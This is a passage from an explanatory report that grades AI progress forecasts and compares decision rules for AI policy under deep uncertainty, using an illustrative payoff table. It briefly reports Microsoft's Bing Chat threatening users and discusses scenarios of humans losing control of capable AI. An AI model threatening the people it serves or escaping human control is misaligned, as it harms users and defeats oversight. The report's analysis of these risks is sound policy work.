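The grade also depends on how the graders calculate it. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as benchmarks and revenue, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions directly gave 75%, and their median was 84%. On time horizons, AI progressed at 1.04 times the pace implied by the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclosed all this, but they were grading their own forecasts.

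Even with the lower grade, *AI 2027* was a much better guide to this period than most forecasts. As Todd points out, it described the course its authors thought most likely, and the midpoint of the outcomes they considered possible was later. They should therefore have expected events to run somewhat behind the scenario.

### Whether the errors run one way

For years, forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest organised by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They knew about that mistake when Steinhardt repeated the contest, but they underestimated progress again.

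Todd finds the same pattern in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main exception, since developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

The most famous predictions have often been too bold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had settled five of its 11 prominent forecasts by September 2026. It counted only one as a success, the forecast that AI would win Olympiad gold. The failures included forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site collects the "loudest" predictions, and bold predictions are more likely to attract attention.

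Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether this would last, so he put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores on a test rise. When a score goes from 2% to 4%, it is tempting to expect another two points next time. If progress multiplies the score instead, the equivalent step from 10% leads to 20%, not 12%. (This can't continue up to 100%, so growth slows near the top.)

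People who use forecasts can correct for a steady bias if they know about it. If milestones have usually arrived in half the time a panel expected, a government could halve the panel's next estimate. But the panel may have already corrected for the bias, and halving its estimate would then make it worse. Todd, for example, says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. The right correction also depends on the forecaster, since halving the times in *AI 2027* would have given dates that were far too early.

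For tests of AI's abilities, the record still gives a government good reason to assume that the median expert is more likely to underestimate the speed of progress than to overestimate it. A government that waited for experts to agree that an ability was close would often have waited until AI already had it.

### Dates for AGI

Researchers can't grade forecasts of when AGI will arrive until it does, but they can check whether the forecasts are consistent with one another and how they change as evidence comes in.

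The research group AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. In its October 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. In a survey about a year earlier, it had been 2060. A 13-year shift in so short a time suggests that the earlier estimate wasn't reliable enough to base a 20-year plan on.

The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the median answer was 2116. The 69-year gap makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the second question also requiring businesses to deploy the machines, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. More likely, people picture something different when they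 think of jobs, and few of them work out a date from first principles. Asking the question differently can move the median by ten to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

Analysts also add some uncertainty when they process survey answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts have to use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's three points and to combine the curves.

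AI Impacts ran a later survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Less than two years after the survey, AI appears to have solved such a problem. This is the clearest evidence that surveyed researchers can be wrong by decades about AI, although it concerns one ability and not AGI as a whole.

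More careful reasoning doesn't guarantee an accurate date either. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the human brain as one guide to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, and then estimated when researchers would have that much. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander credits Cotra with seeing that growth in computing power would drive the AI boom, when many critics disagreed. But Cotra's estimates centred on the 2050s, which Alexander thinks was about 20 years too late. He is judging them against newer forecasts, so his verdict could still change.

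Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and think this agreement strengthens the signal. The agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, because all these forecasters see the same new AI systems and read one another's work. Repeated moves in one direction can also be a sign of bias. If a forecast reflects everything the forecaster knows, nobody should be able to predict which way it will move next. For example, someone who expects to raise a probability from 10% to 30% next year has no reason to say 10% today.

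The AI Futures Project has at least revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that they now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by a new AI model, cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

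That second change shows how much such a model depends on judgement. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be. They began to rely more on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

### The November 2026 updates

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers, including the best in the world, would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest in the group, had given only a 50% chance of it before 2029.

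Their main evidence was an investigation by METR. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can't properly check this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version because, the company said, it could help competitors. A co-founder of the company agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR also depends on Anthropic for access.

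Forecasters who had followed AI for years underestimated how much AI R&D would accelerate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thought the companies' public statements had already made a larger speed-up likely. Even so, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were now overreacting.

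Later that month, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

This gives a rough test of the case for extending trends. In March 2025, the time horizon was about an hour, and METR's published trend had it doubling every seven months. Extending that trend for 20 months would have predicted a time horizon of about seven hours for November 2026, but the measured one was nearly four times as long. The prediction would still have been far more accurate than assuming that progress would soon stop. METR has changed its tasks since March 2025, so the two measurements aren't strictly comparable.

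The measurements come largely from software tasks whose answers a computer can check, and much real work isn't like that. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is for a similar success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam relies on this comparison to argue that METR's tests exaggerate what AI can do at work. He also argues that, at an 80% success rate, the gap between METR's results and OpenAI's grew between June and October.

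Naam makes a strong case against reading a time horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. His evidence is less informative about the direction of change, because OpenAI's figure rose from 23% in March to 46%. A government that wants to know whether AI can do a particular job would do better to test it on that job.

### Money, work and public opinion

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been both too high and too low, with the largest errors in forecasts of revenue. The enthusiasts who forecast benchmark results so well expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion according to Epoch AI. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple,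 and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

The errors continued in 2026. Superforecasters on the expert panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* was too low, forecasting $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Cotra, who had taken part in the 2025 survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high and her revenue forecast much too low. People usually warn about the opposite mistake, which is expecting impressive benchmark results to turn into useful products too quickly.

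Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The enthusiasts overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Some forecasters had predicted a surge of worry about jobs.

Most forecasters also expected that AI wouldn't yet have had large effects on GDP or employment, and Todd reports that they were right. This gives a labour ministry only limited evidence of their skill, because predicting no change is usually safe for slow-moving figures, as the tournament's simple rule showed. Someone who always predicts no change will be wrong in the year a large change comes, when a correct forecast would matter most. No forecast of a large AI-driven change in employment has yet come true on schedule, so there is no evidence that anyone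 can time one.

Epoch AI suggests that social effects are harder to forecast partly because people have less data on them. Each new model brings new benchmark scores, but the few figures on how workers use AI are recent. Better statistics on social effects would probably improve these forecasts more than better forecasters would.

### Why there is no record on catastrophe

Nobody can have a track record of predicting the kinds of AI catastrophe people fear most, because none has happened. If one caused human extinction, nobody could check the forecasts afterward.

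When a catastrophe doesn't happen, this provides very little evidence about which of two low estimates was better. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, and another at 0.1%. If none happens, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 99% and the second 99.9%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only about 1.009. The next group of tournament questions, which resolves in 2030, will therefore hardly help to settle the dispute over extinction estimates.

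The institute hoped that accuracy on ordinary questions would show whose estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and how high they put any of the long-term risks. The experts were less wrong about AI's abilities, which could be a reason to trust them more about AI. But the groups disagreed most about whether people will keep control of very capable AI, and superforecasters could accept those results and still think that people will.

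Forecasters have a small record on warning signs. In the 2025 survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from medium to high for its models helping with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did. According to Epoch AI, many respondents hadn't expected models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI's rating for persuasion risk would rise to high, but OpenAI dropped the category, so the question became void. This can happen to any forecast that depends on a company's own ratings.

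Some warnings now cover periods short enough to check. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very many people or the government would be overthrown, according to Mother Jones. If neither happens by May 2027, it will be hard to say how wrong he was, because he gave no numerical probability.

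### AI systems as forecasters

Until recently, a ministry that wanted good forecasts had to pay a team of people and wait weeks. AI systems now produce similar forecasts in minutes. Typically, a company takes a model such as ChatGPT or Claude and adds software that makes it search for news, consult many sources and combine several estimates.

For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One read 212 sources in five minutes, cost $8 and answered 7%. The other answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The similarity of the answers suggests that the systems reasoned well, but all three forecasters probably used much the same evidence, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.

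The evidence is much better on short-term questions. Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. According to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier, they had led by about 20 points. In a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, AI systems took the top two places in September, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Forecasters on the site had underestimated AI's forecasting ability, putting the chance of an AI victory at 15% when Alexander wrote about the contest that summer.

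Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far on ForecastBench, another widely used comparison of human and AI forecasters, are mostly short-term ones about published data series. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people, so it has an interest in saying this, but the same limit applies to every test of these AI systems, because none of the systems has existed long enough to have a ten-year record.

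Governments also need to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. It adds that, according to experts, newer systems were probably still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

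### Whether forecasting is near its limit

AI systems might eventually forecast far better than anyone can now, if they keep improving and enough of the future is predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. They think these people are already close to the best possible accuracy, and that chance causes most of their remaining errors.

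Daniel Reeves, who studied prediction markets, supports this view with a paper he co-wrote in 2010. In that paper, prediction markets for American football games and box-office revenue had errors only 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. One football model used little more than the teams' past results and which team was at home. If thousands of people betting money can't do much better than such models, there may be little left to predict.

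Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, and gives about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people. He points out that sports leagues try to make games unpredictable, for example by limiting what teams may spend on players. Geopolitics has no such rules, and some of its questions are easy. On Metaculus, professional forecasters improve on guessing 50% by 0.13 points of Brier score. The equivalent gain in Reeves's sports data was 0.04.

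Alexander then estimates how much room is left for forecasts to improve. On a scale where the average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100, he considers possible limits for AI of 56, 65 and 85. For the highest, he assumes that the best human forecasters are as far from perfect as the best chess players are. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, he calculates that an AI at these limits would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%. He presents these as back-of-the-envelope figures, and they rely on comparisons that could easily be wrong.

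The tie at Metaculus doesn't settle the argument, because both sides expected AI to reach human level. They disagree about what happens next, which Alexander thinks will be clear within a year or two. He expects only moderate gains on ordinary questions.

### From next month to the next decade

Forecasts are usually less accurate for more distant events. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the accuracy of the political experts in Tetlock's earlier research declined towards chance about five years ahead. The AI record fits this pattern. The enthusiasts' one-year forecasts of test scores were mostly close, while the tournament's three-year forecasts missed badly, although different people made the two sets of forecasts.

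Alexander argues that some long-range questions about AI may be unusually predictable. Whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 depends largely on how AI improves and how economies respond to cheap labour, and someone who understood both well enough might know almost the whole answer. No forecaster, human or AI, has yet shown that understanding. The outcome also depends on what governments allow and how the public reacts, which are political events that forecasters find hard to predict even a few years ahead.

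Alexander himself isn't ready to trust AI systems this far. He asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by computer checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. His allies were putting much of their money and effort into such a treaty, and he admits that the numbers worried him. He decided that the question was too unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate, and noted that AI experts had forecast AI better than superforecasters before. He may be right, but neither he nor the systems have a record on such questions that would show it.

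## What to do when no probabilities can be trusted

If a government concludes from this record that it can't trust anyone's probability of an AI disaster, it still has to choose a policy. To do that, it needs a rule for comparing options whose results depend on unknown facts. There are several such rules, and they can lead to completely different choices.

### One table, three answers

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. Under Proceed, the government leaves companies free to build and release AI. Under Prepare, companies still build and release AI, but the government pays for safety research, testing and emergency plans, which slows them down a little. Under Restrict, the government limits how capable AI systems may become. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for society, and zero means no change from today.

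| Policy | Slow progress | Fast and manageable | Fast and dangerous | Average | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 60 | 100 | −60 | 33.3 | −60 | 50 |
| Prepare | 50 | 80 | −40 | 30 | −40 | 30 |
| Restrict | 30 | 20 | −10 | 13.3 | −10 | 80 |

A government with no reason to think one future more likely than another could give each the same probability and pick the policy with the best average outcome. Laplace, whose reasoning about sunrises is the basis for Davidson's estimates, proposed this principle in 1774. The rule takes every outcome into account, and here it favours Proceed.

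However, the answer depends on how officials divide up the futures, even when they have learned nothing new about AI. Suppose they replace "fast and dangerous" with two futures, one in which criminals misuse AI and one in which people lose control of it, each with the same payoffs as before. Each of the four futures now gets 25%, and Prepare has the best average, 12.5 against 10 for Proceed. If officials instead split "fast and dangerous" into three futures, Restrict has the best average, 4 against 2 for Prepare and −4 for Proceed.

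A more cautious government could choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule is called maximin, and Sinn (1980), who defended equal weights, traces it to the statistician Abraham Wald. It favours Restrict, which guarantees an outcome no worse than −10. The rule needs no probabilities, and its choice stays the same if the danger is divided into several futures.

But maximin compares policies only by their worst outcomes. If Restrict scored −9 in both of the other futures, so that society lost all the benefits of AI and a bit more, Restrict would still be the maximin choice. Maximin also has the least mathematical support in the kind of case for which people usually recommend it. The mathematician John Milnor compared rules like these by the axioms they satisfy, starting with *Games Against Nature* (1951), a study for RAND. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that his axioms single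 out maximin only if the payoffs in different futures overlap. In the table they don't, since every outcome in the dangerous future is worse than every outcome in the other two. A government could then ignore the dangerous future altogether without breaking the axioms, though that is hardly a good reason to ignore it.

Minimax regret, which Sinn credits to Jürg Niehans and Leonard Savage, means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is Prepare, which is never more than 30 points behind the best choice, while Proceed can be 50 behind and Restrict 80. The rule should appeal to officials who will be judged in hindsight, since it limits how wrong they can be in either direction.

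The best-known defect of minimax regret is that adding an option that is then rejected can change the choice among the others. Suppose a minister proposes a crash programme to build AGI, with payoffs of 40, 140 and −100. Its largest regret is 90, so the government rejects it. But 140 is now the best payoff in the manageable future, which raises the regret of Prepare there from 20 to 60. The largest regret of Proceed is still 50, so under this rule the government should switch from Prepare to Proceed.

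### Using a range of probabilities

A government that can't name a single probability may still be able to name a range. Suppose it puts the chance of the dangerous future between 10% and 50%, and splits the rest equally between the other two futures. As the chance rises across that range, the expected value falls from 66 to 10 for Proceed, from 54.5 to 12.5 for Prepare, and from 21.5 to 7.5 for Restrict. Proceed is best at the low end and Prepare at the high end. Restrict is never best, because Prepare beats it throughout the range.

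The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a range to a committee whose members each hold a definite opinion. An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg gives one reason to use ranges. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities can explain both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. A range can explain them, because these people are avoiding bets whose odds they don't know.

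The drawback is that the committee has ruled out Restrict but still can't choose between Proceed and Prepare. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several ways to go further. A government could compare the policies by their lowest expected value within the range, which favours Prepare, or by their highest, which favours Proceed. To choose between these rules, it has to decide how cautious to be, just as it would without a range.

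The result also depends heavily on the limits of the range. If the range stopped at 40%, only Proceed would be left, and if it reached 60%, all three policies would remain options. The equal split between the other two futures matters too. Someone who gives danger and slow progress a 50% chance each, and fast, manageable progress no chance, should choose Restrict, which then scores 10, against 5 for Prepare and 0 for Proceed.

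The philosopher Adam Elga found a further problem when decisions come one after another. Suppose a bookmaker offers two bets in turn on the same toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But a person whose probability of heads runs from 0 to 100% has no clear reason to take either bet, and might refuse both. Other philosophers have since proposed rules that forbid refusing both, while some think it can be reasonable.

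If a probability is given as a range of 0 to 100%, no evidence short of proof can narrow it. However strong the evidence is, the range includes probabilities so close to 0 or 100% that the evidence barely changes them. People who say they have no idea how AI will turn out can't mean quite this, because then they could learn nothing about it without proof.

### Why no rule is free of defects

Each of these defects might look like a reason to choose a different rule. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can satisfy five reasonable conditions at once:

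- Adding an option doesn't change how the others compare.
- If two options differ only in that they swap payoffs between two futures, and neither future seems more probable, the options are equally good.
- Splitting a future into two identical ones changes nothing.
- An option that is never worse than another, and sometimes better, is preferable.
- If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

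To prove this, suppose option A has a payoff of 2 in one future and 1 in another, while option B has payoffs of 1 and 2. They are equally good, because their payoffs are the same but swapped. Now split the second future in two, so that A's payoffs are 2, 1, 1 and B's are 1, 2, 2. A and B should still be equally good. Add an option C with payoffs of 2, 2, 1. C and B are equally good, because they differ only in swapping the payoffs of the first and last futures, so C and A must be equally good too. But C is never worse than A and has a higher payoff in the middle future, so it must be better than A, which contradicts their being equally good.

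Gustafsson concludes that any plausible rule will be sensitive to how people divide up the futures, so this sensitivity can't be a special objection to equal weights. He considers counting two futures as different only if some possible action would turn out differently in them. That would remove duplicates, but he expects it to produce an enormous number of futures, because a small difference nearly always matters for some action.

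Officials also have to fill in the table before they can use any of these rules, which is hard if, as Nordström warns, they don't know which outcomes are possible. Much of the disagreement about AI policy may therefore be about which columns to include and what numbers to put in them, rather than which rule to use.

### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, March 2023) that nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of a radically new technology. The first people to use fire or the printing press had no idea what would come of it, yet the world is better off because they went ahead. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

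Cowen needs several claims besides agnosticism to argue for going ahead with AI. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change in which most Americans have lived is ending anyway, so carrying on as before isn't an option. He expects AI to bring immense benefits and to help with other existential risks. He also thinks that if America waits, it will have to deal with Chinese AI instead, and that an international agreement is unattainable.

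These claims change the numbers for Restrict. If American restrictions only caused dangerous AI to arrive from abroad instead, Restrict would score −60 in the dangerous future, the same as Proceed, and it already scores lower than Proceed in the other two futures. Restrict would then never be the better choice, whatever the probabilities. So Cowen's conclusion depends mostly on his view of what will happen by default. But his claims about China, diplomacy and the benefits of AI are forecasts about the period that he says nobody can predict.

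Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to argue that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He asks readers to imagine a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would be reassured by having no idea what it might do.

He also rejects the argument that extinction is only one of many possibilities. The aliens might be missionaries, scientists, or long dead, or they might only want to buy uranium. Someone who lists a hundred such stories could conclude that the chance of the aliens killing everyone is 1%, and could lower it further by inventing more. The result depends on how the futures are divided, just as the best policy in the table changed when officials divided up the danger, though here the extra futures are harmless.

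The objection also applies to Alexander's own advice to give 50% to a statement one knows nothing about. If someone gives 50% to "AI will be dangerous", Prepare is the best policy in the table, but if the same person instead gives each of the table's three futures a third, Proceed is best. Alexander didn't base his own estimate on ignorance, though. He put the chance of extinction by AI at 33% after thinking about it at length, and he wanted Cowen to give a number too.

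Alexander is right that ignorance is no reason to expect a good outcome. But the best part of Cowen's argument is that the old stability is ending anyway, and Alexander leaves this out of the three interpretations he considers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who debated Cowen at a conference, addresses it in For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He agrees that the stability is ending and that America must beat China, but says America also needs reliable control of what would be the most powerful weapon ever made, and isn't on course to have it. He therefore wants to focus on what people can do to prepare. He also says Cowen was wrong to think recent AI progress was unpredictable. So two people can agree with Cowen about what will happen by default and still choose different rows of the table.

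Cowen also argues that people who worry about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state, according to a summary of the interview quoted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023). If we subtracted 40 points from every outcome of Restrict in the table to account for lost freedom, Restrict's worst score would be −50, and even maximin would favour Prepare. In a later interview, quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world", which sounds more like a low estimate than no estimate.

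### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky is at least as sceptical as Cowen about predicting when AGI will arrive, but he draws the opposite conclusion. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from an experiment in which groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed about leaving.

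Yudkowsky argues that no event will be a clear sign that AGI is near. People will always be able to argue about what a new result means, as they did when computers won at chess and Go, and even those closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. At a conference where a panel of AI researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. After a silence, only two answered. He concluded that anyone who waits for a clear sign will probably act too late.

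"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, poses a serious challenge to adaptive plans, which depend on warning signs. One answer is that a government can create a fire alarm by agreeing on a trigger in advance. Yudkowsky doubted that people would agree on a sign, and expected anyone who proposed one to be contradicted by the next person who proposed another. A reader of the essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood, and suggested that training might matter more than the clarity of the sign.

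Unpredictable timing is still not enough to justify preparing now. In the table, Prepare scores 10 points lower than Proceed if progress is slow, 20 lower if it is fast and manageable, and 20 higher if it is dangerous. If early safety work achieved nothing, Prepare would have no advantage even when progress is dangerous, and the government would have no reason to fund the work. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also depends on his claim that researchers can already do useful work, which he supports by citing several research agendas. He borrows the AI researcher Stuart Russell's comparison that people would start planning today if aliens were due to land in 30 years, though in that example everyone knows the aliens are coming.

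When to start also depends on how long the preparations will take. One commenter thought that researchers wouldn't solve the problem of giving AI the right values within 50 years, and wanted serious work to begin even if superhuman AI were certain to be a century away. On that view, even a perfect forecast of when AGI will arrive wouldn't weaken the case for starting now.

### Preparing for the worst case

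Tokson recommends maximin. He says many scholars of regulation accept it when a new technology has uncertain costs and benefits and carries a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. He thinks AI clearly meets these conditions, and he prefers meaningful regulation now to a hands-off approach or a flexible wait-and-see policy.

A government can't call a risk nontrivial, however, without at least a rough idea of its probability. Tokson gets his from a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. Requiring a nontrivial risk makes his argument more sensible than pure maximin, because a government doesn't have to react to every disaster someone can imagine. But it also means that he needs the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. Tokson also accepts that regulation would be wrong if its uncertain damage to innovation probably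 outweighed the uncertain harms of AI, whereas someone who applied maximin strictly wouldn't weigh the two.

The regulation he supported was also milder than the policy maximin favours in the table. His example, SB 1047, was closer to Prepare than to Restrict. The Californian bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on companies developing the most advanced models.

Maximin gives no guidance if every policy could end in catastrophe. Cowen thinks AI may help people deal with other existential risks, so a country that restricts AI might be destroyed by something AI would have prevented. If extinction is the worst outcome of all three policies, they tie. To break the tie, the government has to decide that one route to extinction is more likely than another or too far-fetched to count, and both are judgements about probability.

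### Who has to prove what

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so companies stay free to build AI if the evidence is too weak to justify them. They say they would examine low estimates just as critically if anyone used those to argue for restrictions.

That burden of proof comes from their principle about liberty, and it would apply even if everyone agreed on the numbers in the table. Other areas of law place the burden differently. A company usually has to show regulators that a new medicine is safe before selling it, so if nobody knows whether the medicine is safe, the company can't sell it. Uncertainty about AI helps whichever side doesn't carry the burden, so a government needs other grounds for deciding who carries it.

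Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible. In the table, Prepare fails this test compared with Proceed, because it scores lower in both futures without the danger. A commenter on their essay agreed with the test but asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Proceed fails this second test because it has the worst score in the dangerous future. To pass both tests, a policy would need enough ordinary benefits to outweigh its drawbacks even without the danger.

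They also warn against reasoning that resembles Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because believers stand to gain infinite happiness. Some people reason similarly that extinction would prevent so many future lives that reducing even a tiny chance of it should come before everything else. Suppose the losses in the table's dangerous future were a million times larger, with the other two futures still equally likely. Restrict would then have the highest expected value whenever the chance of danger was above about 1 in 750,000. The decision would depend on whether the true chance is above or below that number, which nobody can tell.

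The comparison with Pascal is a strong objection to acting on one-in-a-million risks. It doesn't work as well against an estimate of 1%, since people routinely insure their homes against less likely events. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the 1% estimate for a different reason, which is that no sound method supports it. The comparison also applies to restricting AI, which might itself have a tiny chance of leading to extinction. The expected value then depends on which of the two tiny chances is larger.

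### When a demand for evidence favours doing nothing

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that demands strong evidence before it regulates is not neutral. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Companies also have a legal reason not to document dangers, because such documents can be used against them in court.

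Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and there is no data on a disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. Casper and colleagues add that industries have exploited demands for evidence. A doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy later said much the same. In all these cases the danger turned out to be real. Estimating how often early warnings are right would also require counting the false alarms.

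Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what companies may do with AI. But they see it as a reason to hurry with rules about how companies go about it, such as requirements to register large models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, because these rules produce the missing evidence. This narrows their disagreement with the calls for evidence-based policy that they criticise, which mostly demand a high standard of evidence for drastic measures. They consider the burden of the extra paperwork practically negligible next to the possible harms. Some worry that such rules would lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happened, it would be because the information had persuaded people.

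Their case rests largely on cost. Suppose Prepare lowered the score in the table by only one point in each of the two futures without danger, so that it scored 59, 99 and −40. It would then have the best average, 39.3, the smallest maximum regret, and the highest expected value at every probability of danger from 10% to 50%. Only maximin would still favour Restrict. But this assumes that cheap rules would reduce the harm as much as the more expensive version of Prepare did. Reports and registers can do that only if someone with the power to act reads them.

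## Which AI policies hold up across different futures

The middle policy in the table of payoffs, Prepare, became the best choice under almost every rule once it cost next to nothing. People who disagree about most of AI policy say that such cheap and useful measures exist, and they often call them "no regret" policies. These policies never leave a country worse off than doing nothing, but in a particular future they can still do far worse than the best option, and regret measures that gap.

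The usual candidates are defences against attack, rules that produce information, and commitments to act once AI reaches a stated ability.

### Defences against any attacker

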